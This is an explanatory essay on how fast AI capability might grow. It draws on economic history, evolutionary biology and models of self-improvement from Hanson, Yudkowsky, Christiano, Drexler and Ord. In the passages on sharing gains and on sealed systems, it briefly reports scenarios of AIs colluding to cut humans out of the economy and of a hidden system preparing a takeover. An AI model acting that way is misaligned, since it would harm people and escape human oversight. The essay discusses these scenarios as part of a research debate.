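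Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found some independent support for a link between population and tools when they compared fishing and other marine equipment in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Critics including Mark Collard and Krist Vaesen reply that among hunter-gatherers more widely, climate and the risk of going hungry explain toolkits better than population does. Tasmanians may also have had good reasons to give up fish, since seals and land animals could provide more fat for the effort. The archaeological record shows that the isolated Tasmanians lost some tools, but researchers still dispute whether isolation was the cause.

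The case also transfers imperfectly to machines. Software makes exact copies, so α is zero for any skill a system already has, and an isolated AI wouldn't lose that skill. A large population would still supply more variants to choose from, but in Henrich's model that benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from a thousand to a million roughly doubles it. The million learners could also be copies inside one company. Yudkowsky gives the same answer here as he does about farming and science, that people built up all this knowledge without being able to redesign their brains.

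### Two meanings of intelligence

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks much of the disagreement comes from using "intelligence" to mean two things. One is an individual's cognitive abilities, roughly what IQ tests try to measure. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which also depends on machines, materials, energy and other people. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon, for example, requires all of these. Vinding argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion treat the first kind as almost the whole of the second, and so expect AI to remove the main obstacle to growth once it surpasses human thinkers.

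Vinding considers human thinking one bottleneck among many. People living 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and in some groups 15 to 20 per cent larger, yet their economies hardly grew. Tools and shared knowledge have improved enormously since then. Because tools help make better tools, the economy as a whole already undergoes a kind of recursive self-improvement. If combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people rebuilt them, even though nobody had become less clever. If thinking takes half the time needed to develop a technology, and building and testing take the other half, even instant thinking would only double the pace. Vinding therefore expects AI to continue existing trends in growth.

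The history of brains and tools is good evidence that growth can speed up without better brains. But brain design hardly varied over the period, so this history is weak evidence that better brains would add little. Yudkowsky says in Hanson and Yudkowsky that to see brain circuitry vary, one has to look at chimpanzees.

Vinding adds that many technologies are approaching physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are often about 90 per cent efficient. Other machines, such as heat pumps, are much further from their limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump would deliver about thirty units of heat for each unit of electricity, while current ones deliver about four. A few mature technologies don't mean that progress will slow in general, and a civilisation that had perfected its motors could still improve its software.

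### AI as a collection of services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, describes advanced AI as a large set of specialised services, often from separate firms. He separates the service of doing a task from the service of learning how to do it. One system might suggest designs for a new AI product while others build it, test it, monitor it in use and assess customer feedback. Together they could automate AI development without any one system rewriting itself. Peter McCluskey, a reader of the report, says this takes the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement. Hanson also discusses the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?*.

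Drexler expects the services to reach superintelligent levels collectively before anyone can easily build a strongly self-modifying agent. By then, the world would already have most of what such an agent could offer, so the agent would have much less chance of overtaking everyone. Hanson notes that Drexler's claim is about the lumpiness of tasks, while his own is about the lumpiness of innovation. Even if an industry progresses steadily through thousands of small discoveries, one large system could still do the work better than many narrow ones.

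The main objections are about efficiency. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks services will come first, but that a single agent will do better at most tasks once someone can build one. He points to vision and language, where systems that learned a whole task from start to finish beat those with hand-designed parts. Another critic whom Hanson quotes adds that services needing similar abilities might work better as one system. In McCluskey's example of curing cancer, people would have to break the job into smaller goals and check them. He guesses this could delay the cure by hours to months, which might tempt someone to use an agent instead.

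Hanson answers with the economics of firms. Most scholars, he says, don't think unregulated firms would become huge, although Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies and many people found this plausible. Economists have since found that a company does better to make something itself than to buy it when the work needs close coordination with the company's main decisions, or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

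In 2019 Drexler listed translation, image recognition and speech recognition as separate services, but single general-purpose models can now do all three. Tasks have turned out to be less separable than he expected. Still, several companies sell such models, and customers mostly use them for limited jobs, so combining many tasks in one model hasn't by itself produced a single supplier.

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of black boxes that behaved like people but cost less, and that nobody ever opened a box to make the brain inside bigger, faster or better designed. The complaint also applies to Drexler's services, although Drexler does allow for redesign, since some of his services exist to improve others. His argument depends on developers continuing to gain more from improving the whole collection than from joining its parts into one mind.

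### Intelligence as a social process

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a research team at Google, go further and argue that intelligence was never an individual matter. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the idea of one mind bootstrapping itself to godlike powers "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts, for example, did not know how they affected the wider economy.

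Their one experimental finding concerns DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers had rewarded such models only for correct answers, but the models began to produce something like a debate, in which different points of view question and check each other. When the researchers encouraged this kind of conversation, accuracy on hard problems rose. They infer that good reasoning is a social process even within a single mind, and expect future agents to copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results.

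The experiment supports a claim about how to reason well, but it doesn't show that growth will spread across many owners, because the whole debate took place inside one model. A company could run such a society on its own computers and keep everything it learned. The historical part of the case is mostly interpretation, and one of the claims it rests on is disputed. Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, but when Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017, diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

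Yudkowsky objected in 2008 to treating more minds as a substitute for better ones. He argued that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, and that four chimpanzees don't equal one human, although their combined brain volume is about the same. Evans and colleagues could accept both examples, since they care about how a group is organised as well as how large it is. But better organisation would have to make up for any large difference in the quality of the minds.

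Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects a system that works only on itself to meet diminishing returns because it will run short of new information. More computing power helps greatly with well-defined problems such as chess, proofs and programming. But most real decisions involve people, markets, weather and other things that nobody can predict exactly, and once a system has used the reliable information about them, further thought adds little. Language models made their recent leap by absorbing what billions of people had learned from dealing with the world, and he argues that they have now absorbed most of that knowledge. Rewriting a program's code may make it more efficient, but learning anything new about cancer requires experiments and measurements. Heylighen therefore expects intelligence to grow as a network of people, AI systems and instruments.

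This is mainly an argument, and his evidence for it is thin. He notes that early research in the 1980s on programs that reason about their own workings led to no spectacular advances, but those programs were tiny by today's standards. He also cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who studied only two cases and found that AI agents still do worse than people on open-ended research questions.

Heylighen's argument is strongest against a sealed system, such as Hanson's UberTool, that hides until it is ready to take over. AI companies aren't sealed, because millions of people use their models. AI researchers can also run many of their experiments inside a data centre, because they study software. Yudkowsky disputes how much contact with the world a powerful mind would need. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he suggested that a superintelligence could think of general relativity as a possible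 explanation after watching a few frames of video of a falling apple. The story is a thought experiment about how much an ideal reasoner could learn from evidence, and it doesn't estimate how close a real machine could come. Biologists still have to wait for patients' results to find out whether a drug is safe.

### Growth that doubles in weeks

The fast form of the view relies on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, each growing more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. For comparison, he added the earlier growth in the size of the largest animal brains.

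| Mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | About 550 million years ago | 34 million years |
| Hunting | About 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | Probably within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Growth sped up by a factor of about 150 from brains to hunting, 250 from hunting to farming and 140 from farming to industry. Hanson divided the industrial doubling time by each of these factors to get the forecast in the last row. In an example where the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, world output grows more in the next six years than it had in the previous two million.

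The size of the next jump depends heavily on how Hanson joins the modes. In the model above, which he prefers, one mode can give way to the next sharply or gradually. Farming replaced hunting sharply because both needed the same land and labour, while industry came in gradually because better machines also helped farmers. A second model, which adds four exponential curves, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but it allows the next doubling time to be as long as four years, about a hundred times the preferred estimate. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode of this kind.

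Hanson also tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth over the next hundred years. World output actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum gave 35-fold growth, and the preferred version gave 22-fold. In the preferred version, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when world growth should equal the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. Actual growth in recent years has been about 3 per cent. The older data are also weak because they rest on guesses about ancient populations. Because there have been so few transitions, the history is much better evidence that growth can speed up enormously than it is for any date or rate for the next transition.

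None of this requires a single winner. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson argues that the gains from each transition spread more evenly than those from the one before. Humans displaced their closest relatives, whereas countries that industrialised late still gained a great deal. He thinks all three transitions came mainly from better ways to share innovations. He notes that dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has suddenly sped up and stayed fast only three times. So he doubts that one more influence, such as AI's ability to redesign itself, would cause a fourth such change. The cause he favours for the next transition is the ability to run copies of human brains on computers, which would let the economy produce workers as quickly as it builds machines.

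Yudkowsky rejects Hanson's choice of examples. He thinks the right comparisons are the first molecule that could copy itself and the arrival of human intelligence, and that farming is too small a change to belong with them. Natural selection enlarged human brains during the long hunting period, and they have changed little since farming began, so Hanson's data contain no case of minds improving their own design. Yudkowsky compares extending such a trend to applying the ordinary gas laws to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole. Hanson replies that economists have tested their ideas about growth against many cases, while Yudkowsky relies on new concepts and a couple of ancient events. Economists' models do have a better record, but it comes entirely from economies run by people.

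### Fast growth without a sudden break

Christiano also expects very fast growth, but he sees it as continuous. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long each doubling of world output took after the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Growth is hyperbolic if its rate rises in proportion to output, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. A doubling that took 20 years would be followed by doublings of 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and infinitely many would fit within 40 years. Real growth would reach some limit first. But if output has roughly followed such a curve, a very fast takeoff could continue the long-run pattern without one project making a sudden leap.

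The recent figures don't fit so well. After the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975, the next took 20 years and the one after that has taken longer. Hanson also fitted a hyperbolic curve to his longer series, but its average error was 10 per cent, far higher than that of his exponential modes, and it predicted infinite output in 2004. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on AI risk, notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but adds that nobody can be sure this one will.

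Christiano expects the gains to be widely shared because someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. He gives the same reason for expecting a slow takeoff, as he defines it. By the time a system could transform the economy, other firms would already be selling ones nearly as good, and the profits would have drawn in many more competitors. The leader would have an advantage, but its customers and rivals would be growing quickly too. This argument holds only if the leader's head start gets shorter as growth speeds up, because the same head start creates a larger gap in ability when ability grows faster.

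Yudkowsky's main answer is that the stage of nearly-as-good systems may pass too quickly to matter. He also made a point in 2008 that applies even if Christiano is right about sharing. He said it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than that all of them together won't race ahead of people. AIs that didn't care about humans could agree to cut humans out of the economy. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. His reply assumes that AIs would keep using the same institutions as people, but they might stop if they could build better ones.

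## How fast is trial and error compared with design?

Machine intelligence needs some process for finding improvements, whether it grows through competition among many agents or through one system improving itself. Natural selection has the longest scientific record of any such process, and it uses no foresight. Biologists have worked out limits on its speed and watched it for tens of thousands of generations, so it offers a baseline for asking how much time foresight could save.

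### Selection counted in bits

One bit is the information it takes to rule out half of a set of possibilities. In a blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky uses bits to measure how much selection can do in a generation. In a population of steady size, each couple has on average two children who go on to reproduce. If a couple has 16 children, 14 of them must die or stay childless. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, or three bits. A couple with four children provides one bit. Yudkowsky puts mammals at roughly one bit per generation, because many have more than four young but the fittest don't always survive. That bit is the total for all the genes under selection in the species.

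Robert Worden argued for an even lower limit in 1995. He calculated that the genetic information behind any one part of an organism, such as its brain, typically grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation.

Such limits imply that selection added very little information during human evolution. At 25 years per generation, there have been 280,000 generations in the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. At one bit per generation, selection would have added 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, which is less than most photographs on a phone. Consistent with this, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* puts the genetic similarity between the two species at around 95 per cent.

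The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex greatly raises the limit. Suppose 10,000 genes each come in a good and a bad version, and each child gets a random mix. As with 10,000 coin tosses, the number of good versions averages 5,000 and typically varies by about 50 either way. If only the better half of the children reproduce, which is one bit of selection, they carry on average about 40 more good versions than the generation's average. Mixing then restores the variation, so selection can do the same again. The gain grows with the square root of the number of genes, so a genome 100 times as long gains ten times as many good versions per generation. Without sex, MacKay's population gains at most about one bit per generation.

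Worden replied that MacKay had assumed each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness whatever the other genes are, which isn't true of any real organism. Similarly, two changes that each improve a program can break it when combined. How much a population gains from mixing therefore depends on how independent the parts are.

*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a self-published critique, objects that some organisms are under enormous selection pressure, and Worden's limit rises with the logarithm of that pressure. If a fish lays a million eggs and two survive, selection could in principle provide 19 bits per generation, although each further bit would require twice as many eggs. The critique adds that Worden leaves out culture, which can spread without anyone dying.

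None of these limits applies to ability. If 35 kilobytes of selected changes were enough to turn an ape's brain into a human one, a designer who already knew them would have had very little to write. Selection took millions of years because it could find those changes only by trying variants and losing most of them.

### Why larger populations help so little

In organisms that reproduce without sex, adding competitors speeds selection up less than proportionally. A population a thousand times as large produces a thousand times as many helpful mutations, but most of the extra ones are lost. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2007) explains why.

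The speed of adaptation in the model depends on the population size N, the chance U that an individual acquires a helpful mutation in a given generation, and the advantage s that each such mutation brings. In a small population, helpful mutations are rare. Most die out by chance while only a few individuals carry them, and each one that survives spreads to everyone before the next appears. A mutation survives with a probability of about s and then raises fitness by s, so fitness grows by about NUs² per generation, and doubling the population doubles that rate.

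In a large population, many helpful mutations spread at once. Without sex, they can't come together in one individual unless they arise in the same family line, so the lines compete and most of them lose. The future belongs to descendants of the few fittest individuals. A helpful mutation in an average individual is wasted, because its carriers will lose to the leaders anyway. Extra population helps only indirectly. The leaders' descendants take longer to replace everyone else, and the leaders can pull further ahead of the average in the meantime. The speed then becomes approximately

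**v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] ÷ [ln(s/U)]²**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an advantage of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.00001, so that s/U is 1,000 and the bottom of the fraction is 47.7. For a population of a million, the top is 11.5, and fitness grows by about 0.000024 per generation, or 1 per cent every 414 generations. For a population of a billion, the top is 25.3, and fitness grows by about 0.000053, or 1 per cent every 188 generations. A thousand times the population makes evolution only about 2.2 times as fast.

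Many mutations are wasted. In the population of a million, a mutation that isn't lost to chance early on appears about every ten generations, or about 40 for each 1 per cent step. In the population of a billion, a hundred such mutations appear every generation, or nearly 19,000 for each step.

Competing firms are better off than these microbes because they copy one another's best ideas. In that respect they are more like sexual organisms, which can combine mutations from different lines. Mixing genes more often speeds up adaptation considerably, but in large populations the speed still grows only with the logarithm of population size. Desai and Fisher also assume that helpful mutations never run out, always bring the same advantage and don't affect one another. On those assumptions, fitness would keep rising at a steady rate.

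### Lenski's bacteria

The longest-running test of that last prediction began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Each lives in its own flask of weak sugar solution. Almost every day since, researchers have moved one per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. That takes six to seven doublings, so each population goes through about 2,400 generations a year. The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can thaw an ancestor years later, grow it in the same flask as its descendants and see which multiplies faster.

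By 50,000 generations, the descendants' fitness was about 1.7, meaning they doubled 17 times while the ancestor doubled ten times. Roughly half of that gain had come in the first 5,000 generations. *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) found that a power law, which rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling, fitted the slowdown better than a curve that levels off. On the power-law curve, fitness grows roughly as the tenth root of the number of generations, so ten times as many generations multiply it by only about 1.25. To get from 1.7 to 2.1, the bacteria would need another 450,000 generations, or about 185 years of daily transfers.

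Lenski, Wiser and colleagues followed the populations for another 10,000 generations in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They ran more than 1,100 new competitions, and the power law again did better. The populations differed slightly in fitness, partly because some had evolved higher mutation rates. According to the experiment's website, The LTEE, fitness may increase "forever", or at least for a very long time, even in a constant environment.

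Wiser and colleagues derive the power law from competition between family lines, which wastes good mutations, and from diminishing returns. A mutation that greatly helps a poorly adapted bacterium does less for a well adapted one. Diminishing returns, which Desai and Fisher's formula omits, explain why fitness in the flasks doesn't rise steadily.

In his dissertation, Wiser (2015) found the same kind of curve outside biology, in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with errors and compete. The programs' fitness followed a power law in both the simplest and the most complex environments he tried, so the slowdown may be a general feature of selection.

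Still, the experiment measures progress towards one fixed goal, fast growth on a little sugar. Bigger changes can come when a population finds something else to live on. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate, a chemical that the solution had always contained but that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. None of the other eleven had done so by then. Trial and error can therefore produce a sudden large gain after a long slow period, but nobody could have predicted from the smooth curve when the gain would come or in which flask.

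### What learning and search add

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to compare selection with faster processes, using a population whose members all face the same risk. Suppose animals can nest on high ground, where the young survive only in wet years, or on low ground, where they survive only in dry years, and 90 per cent of years are wet. If every animal nested on high ground, the first dry year would wipe out the population. Over the long run, the population grows fastest if 90 per cent nest on high ground and 10 per cent on low ground, matching the odds of wet and dry years.

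Any other split costs growth. Lo and Zhao call the loss "growth regret". If the chance of a wet year is p and the share of animals that nest on high ground is f, the regret per generation is

**p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]**

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and here it measures how badly behaviour fits the environment. With p at 0.9 and f at 0.5, the regret is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or 0.368. Each generation typically leaves the population 31 per cent smaller than the best behaviour would have, and after ten generations it is about a fortieth of the size it could have been. If f is 0.8, the regret falls to 0.037, and the loss is less than 4 per cent per generation. Moving f three quarters of the way from 0.5 to its best value of 0.9 therefore removes about nine tenths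 of the loss.

Now suppose that the climate changes. A few animals happen to have the right behaviour for the new climate already, and the rest have the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population could adapt:

- **Darwinian.** Nobody changes behaviour, but the well-adapted animals leave more descendants and gradually take over.
- **Lamarckian.** Selection continues, but the badly adapted animals also learn. In each generation they close a fixed fraction of the gap between their behaviour and the best one, and their young inherit the improvement. The name comes from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.
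- **Agent-directed.** Before learning, each badly adapted line also generates several variants of its behaviour. An outside evaluator identifies the best, and the line builds on that one. The agent chooses how many variants to try.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the best behaviour changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and one animal in 10,000 is already suited to the new value. Learning closes a tenth of the gap in each generation, while a variant closes a random part of it, up to half. Lo and Zhao simulated this case 200,000 times.

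| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations until 1% of the regret is left |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 0.82 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 1.4 | 3.9 |

The Darwinian rate is 2Δ, where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. Δ also measures how much faster the well-adapted animals multiply than the rest, so selection works quickly when mistakes greatly reduce reproduction. Selection takes so long here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. If it had been ten times rarer, the population would have needed about 28 more generations. If no animal had started with it, it would never have appeared, because the model leaves out mutation.

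The Lamarckian rate is −2 ln(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes in each generation. Learning doesn't require any individual to start with the right behaviour, but Lo and Zhao prove that it beats selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). In the example, learning must close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. If the nesting animals had to go from 0.5 to 0.9, it would have to close more than 31 per cent.

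Weak learning can even slow a population down. When λ is only 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach the target, against 145 for selection alone. The slow learners improve just enough to keep the best-adapted animals from replacing them, but they still behave less well than those animals. Adding search always speeds learning up. The full ranking, with agent-directed first and Darwinian last, holds for long-run rates if learning passes the threshold, and for average times if the target is also strict enough.

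Part of this ranking comes from the assumptions. Every variant moves in the right direction, and the evaluator always knows which has gone furthest. Real mutations usually do nothing or cause harm, and many changes to a program make it worse. The model shows how much foresight is worth to an agent that has it, and doesn't explain how to get it. (Lo and Zhao disclose that they used AI systems to derive several of the results.)

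The model also measures time in generations, not days, so blind trial with a very short generation time can beat learning with a long one. At the pace of Lenski's bacteria, 145 generations take about three weeks, while 22 rounds of improvement at an AI company, at three months each, would take five and a half years.

### More variants, smaller gains

How much search adds depends on how far a single variant can get. On the easiest problems, one variant could in principle close almost the whole gap. In that case, trying n variants raises the rate by

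**2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)**

which grows roughly as 2 ln n. The first variant contributes 2, the tenth only 0.2 and the thousandth 0.002. Ten variants raise the rate by 5.9 and ten thousand by 19.6, so a thousand times as much search brings 3.3 times the gain. This is the same kind of diminishing return that Desai and Fisher found in microbes, although in Lo and Zhao's model no good variant is lost to competition between family lines. Later variants add little simply because an earlier one has usually done nearly as well.

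On harder problems, where no variant can close more than half of the gap, search can add at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, to the rate, however many variants it tries, compared with 0.61 for a single variant.

When variants cost money, an agent should often stop trying new ones early. Lo and Zhao calculate the cheapest number of variants to try when each costs a twentieth as much as a round of learning. If learning closes a tenth of the gap, the agent should try nine variants on the easiest problems, five if each variant can close up to half of the gap and three if each can close up to a fifth. If learning closes 60 per cent of the gap, the agent needs only seven, two and one. If only speed matters, the agent should try as many variants as it can run at once, but if the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, more search only produces that behaviour sooner.

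On an easy problem, a project that tries 1,000 variants per round gets about three quarters of the search gain of a rival that tries 10,000. Having more copies at work therefore helps one project leave the rest behind less than one might expect, and on hard problems it may hardly help at all.

A lead in the quality of learning is more valuable. As λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the rate from learning alone rises from 1.4 to 4.6 to 9.2, with no upper limit. A system that learned far more from each attempt than its rivals did could widen its lead even if they ran many more copies. Lo and Zhao keep λ fixed, so we can't tell from their model whether a system could use its gains to raise its own λ.

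### How far foresight can replace trials

Good predictions let a designer skip many trials, but they don't necessarily shorten the ones that remain. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses this difference to argue against very fast takeoff. Hendrik Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, where testing whether a medicine is safe can take years.

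In his model, an agent makes progress by testing ideas, a fraction r of which are useful. The agent's intelligence, b, is the probability that it picks the most useful idea available. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of testing a useful idea is therefore b + (1 − b)r. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is.

If half of all ideas are useful, guessing works well, so an agent with b at 0.9 finds useful ideas only 1.7 times as fast as one with b at 0.1. It is 4.8 times as fast if one idea in ten is useful, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. The advantage never exceeds nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare useful ideas are.

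Luuk then simulated agents that had to make a series of discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones. When each test took 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital case. He also added chokepoints, steps that need someone else's permission. In the digital case, these cut the better agent's advantage over the weaker one from 8.6 times to 2.8. The weaker agent already spent most of its time on useless ideas, so waiting for permission made less difference to it.

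The limit of nine times is weaker than it looks, because it depends on setting b, the weaker agent's chance of picking the best available idea, at 0.1. Human scientists may do much worse than that on problems they barely understand, and if b were 0.0009, the limit would be 1,000 times. Besides choosing better ideas, a cleverer researcher may find a quicker test, run many tests at once, or design one experiment that settles several questions. Luuk's model includes none of these improvements, so his limit applies only to better choices among a fixed set of tests.

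Prediction can sometimes replace an experiment entirely, as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures often do. But AlphaFold learned to make them from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory. Its predictions therefore depend on earlier trial and error, though that work doesn't have to be repeated.

The floor Luuk describes is high for medicine and low for much of computing. He accepts that trial and error can be far faster in purely digital work. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine do this kind of work, using language models to propose changes to code and automatic tests to evaluate them. AI research falls in between. Testing a small program takes seconds, but finding out whether a new training method works at full scale can take months and a large share of a company's computers. To save time, researchers test on small models first,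 which helps only to the extent that the small models behave like the large one.

A fast learner that relies on a substitute for the real goal will improve at the wrong thing if the substitute is wrong. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how many successful systems deal with this by having two levels. The inner level learns fast and gets a lot out of each experience, but it works towards a substitute goal. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it selects on real outcomes. A company, for example, plans most of its work through managers and forecasts rather than a market among its departments, but it goes bankrupt if its plans are bad enough for long enough. Similarly, animals learn from pain and pleasure within their lifetimes, while natural selection determines over many lifetimes which things cause pain.

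On this account, foresight combined with slower selection can achieve more than foresight alone. The inner level, which uses foresight, makes nearly all the improvements. The outer level, which selects, needs to supply only a few bits of information now and then, as long as they reflect actual outcomes.

The outer level still needs variation to select from. Bankruptcy can correct bad planning in an industry because other companies, with other plans, take over the customers. A project far ahead of all its competitors would lack this correction. It could create its own outer level by running many different versions of its system and keeping the best, but its own staff or AI would then have to decide what counted as best.

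## Does a self-improvement loop sustain itself?

For one project to get far ahead of the others, each of its gains has to help produce the next. Lo and Zhao's model can't show whether this would happen, because it keeps the learner's skill fixed. Economists devised an equation to explain economic growth in which past progress affects the pace of later progress. AI researchers have adapted it to machines that help build their own successors.

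### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones related the level of technology, A, to the number of researchers, L. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the relation as

**rate of change in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)**

The Greek letters have new meanings here. δ is the productivity of one researcher. λ measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.7, they make only 1.62 times as much, because they repeat one another's work or slow one another down. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate to 76 per cent of what it was.

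With a fixed number of researchers, then, technology grows by a smaller percentage each year. Jones suggested that growth had kept going because better technology supported a larger population. AI could supply researchers much faster than that. Suppose AI can already do research as well as people, and let A stand for its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The workforce is therefore computing power, C, multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

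**rate of change in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)**

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which makes research 1.62 times as fast. It also uses up the easier ideas, which multiplies that speed by 0.76. Research therefore ends up 1.23 times as fast, and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. Any other values with λ − β = 0.3 give the same ratio.

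If the first doubling takes a year and computing power stays constant, the difference between λ and β has these effects:

| λ − β | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7 years | 7 months |
| 0 | 10 years | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 30 years | 242 years |

Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, all possible doublings happen within 5.3 years.

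A stands for efficiency, so the table describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself cleverer. But he says we still lack a model of growing intelligence itself.

### What a shortest possible round would do

In the equation, every gain speeds up research the instant it appears. In practice, developers have to train a new model, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore breaks the growth into rounds and asks when ability could grow without limit by a fixed date. He proves that it does so exactly when two conditions hold:

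- The rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds that halve each time meet this condition. Rounds that last a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first do not, because their total length has no limit.
- The gains don't shrink so fast that their total stays below some ceiling. Adding one point per round is enough.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If every round takes six months, ability could square each round, from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, and still be finite on any given date. If each round takes half as long as the one before, ability passes every finite level by a fixed date, even if it rises by only one point per round.

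Ord doesn't expect anything to become infinite, and doubts that anyone in the field does. A formula that predicts infinity must stop being accurate before then, but it could still describe much of the rise. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord's correction is that if rounds have a minimum length, the same returns still produce growth faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every date.

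The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of shrinking rounds in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI systems running on them take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the twentieth about two minutes. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would happen within four years.

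Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first 3.75 years are the same as before, and computers become 16 times as fast. After that, speed doubles every three months, reaching 32 times the original after four years, 512 times after five and 8,192 times after six. Speed never becomes infinite, but it still grows sixteenfold a year for as long as there are improvements to find. Real chips would probably fall behind this schedule long before doublings took only three months, because each doubling has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and new kinds of chip take a long time to bring into production.

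The length of the shortest round depends on what AI is improving. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, months to improve the main training process of a model, and seconds to improve the software that surrounds a finished model and gives it tools. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the whole. A model that keeps rewriting the software around itself will soon run out of useful changes unless the model also improves. Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

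- **Phase 0.** People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at their pace.
- **Phase 1.** AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself climbs.
- **Phase 2.** Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again but much faster than in phase 0.
- **Phase 3.** Improvements run out and ability levels off.

Phase 2 assumes that each round multiplies ability by a constant factor, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each round added only a constant amount, growth at the minimum length would be linear.

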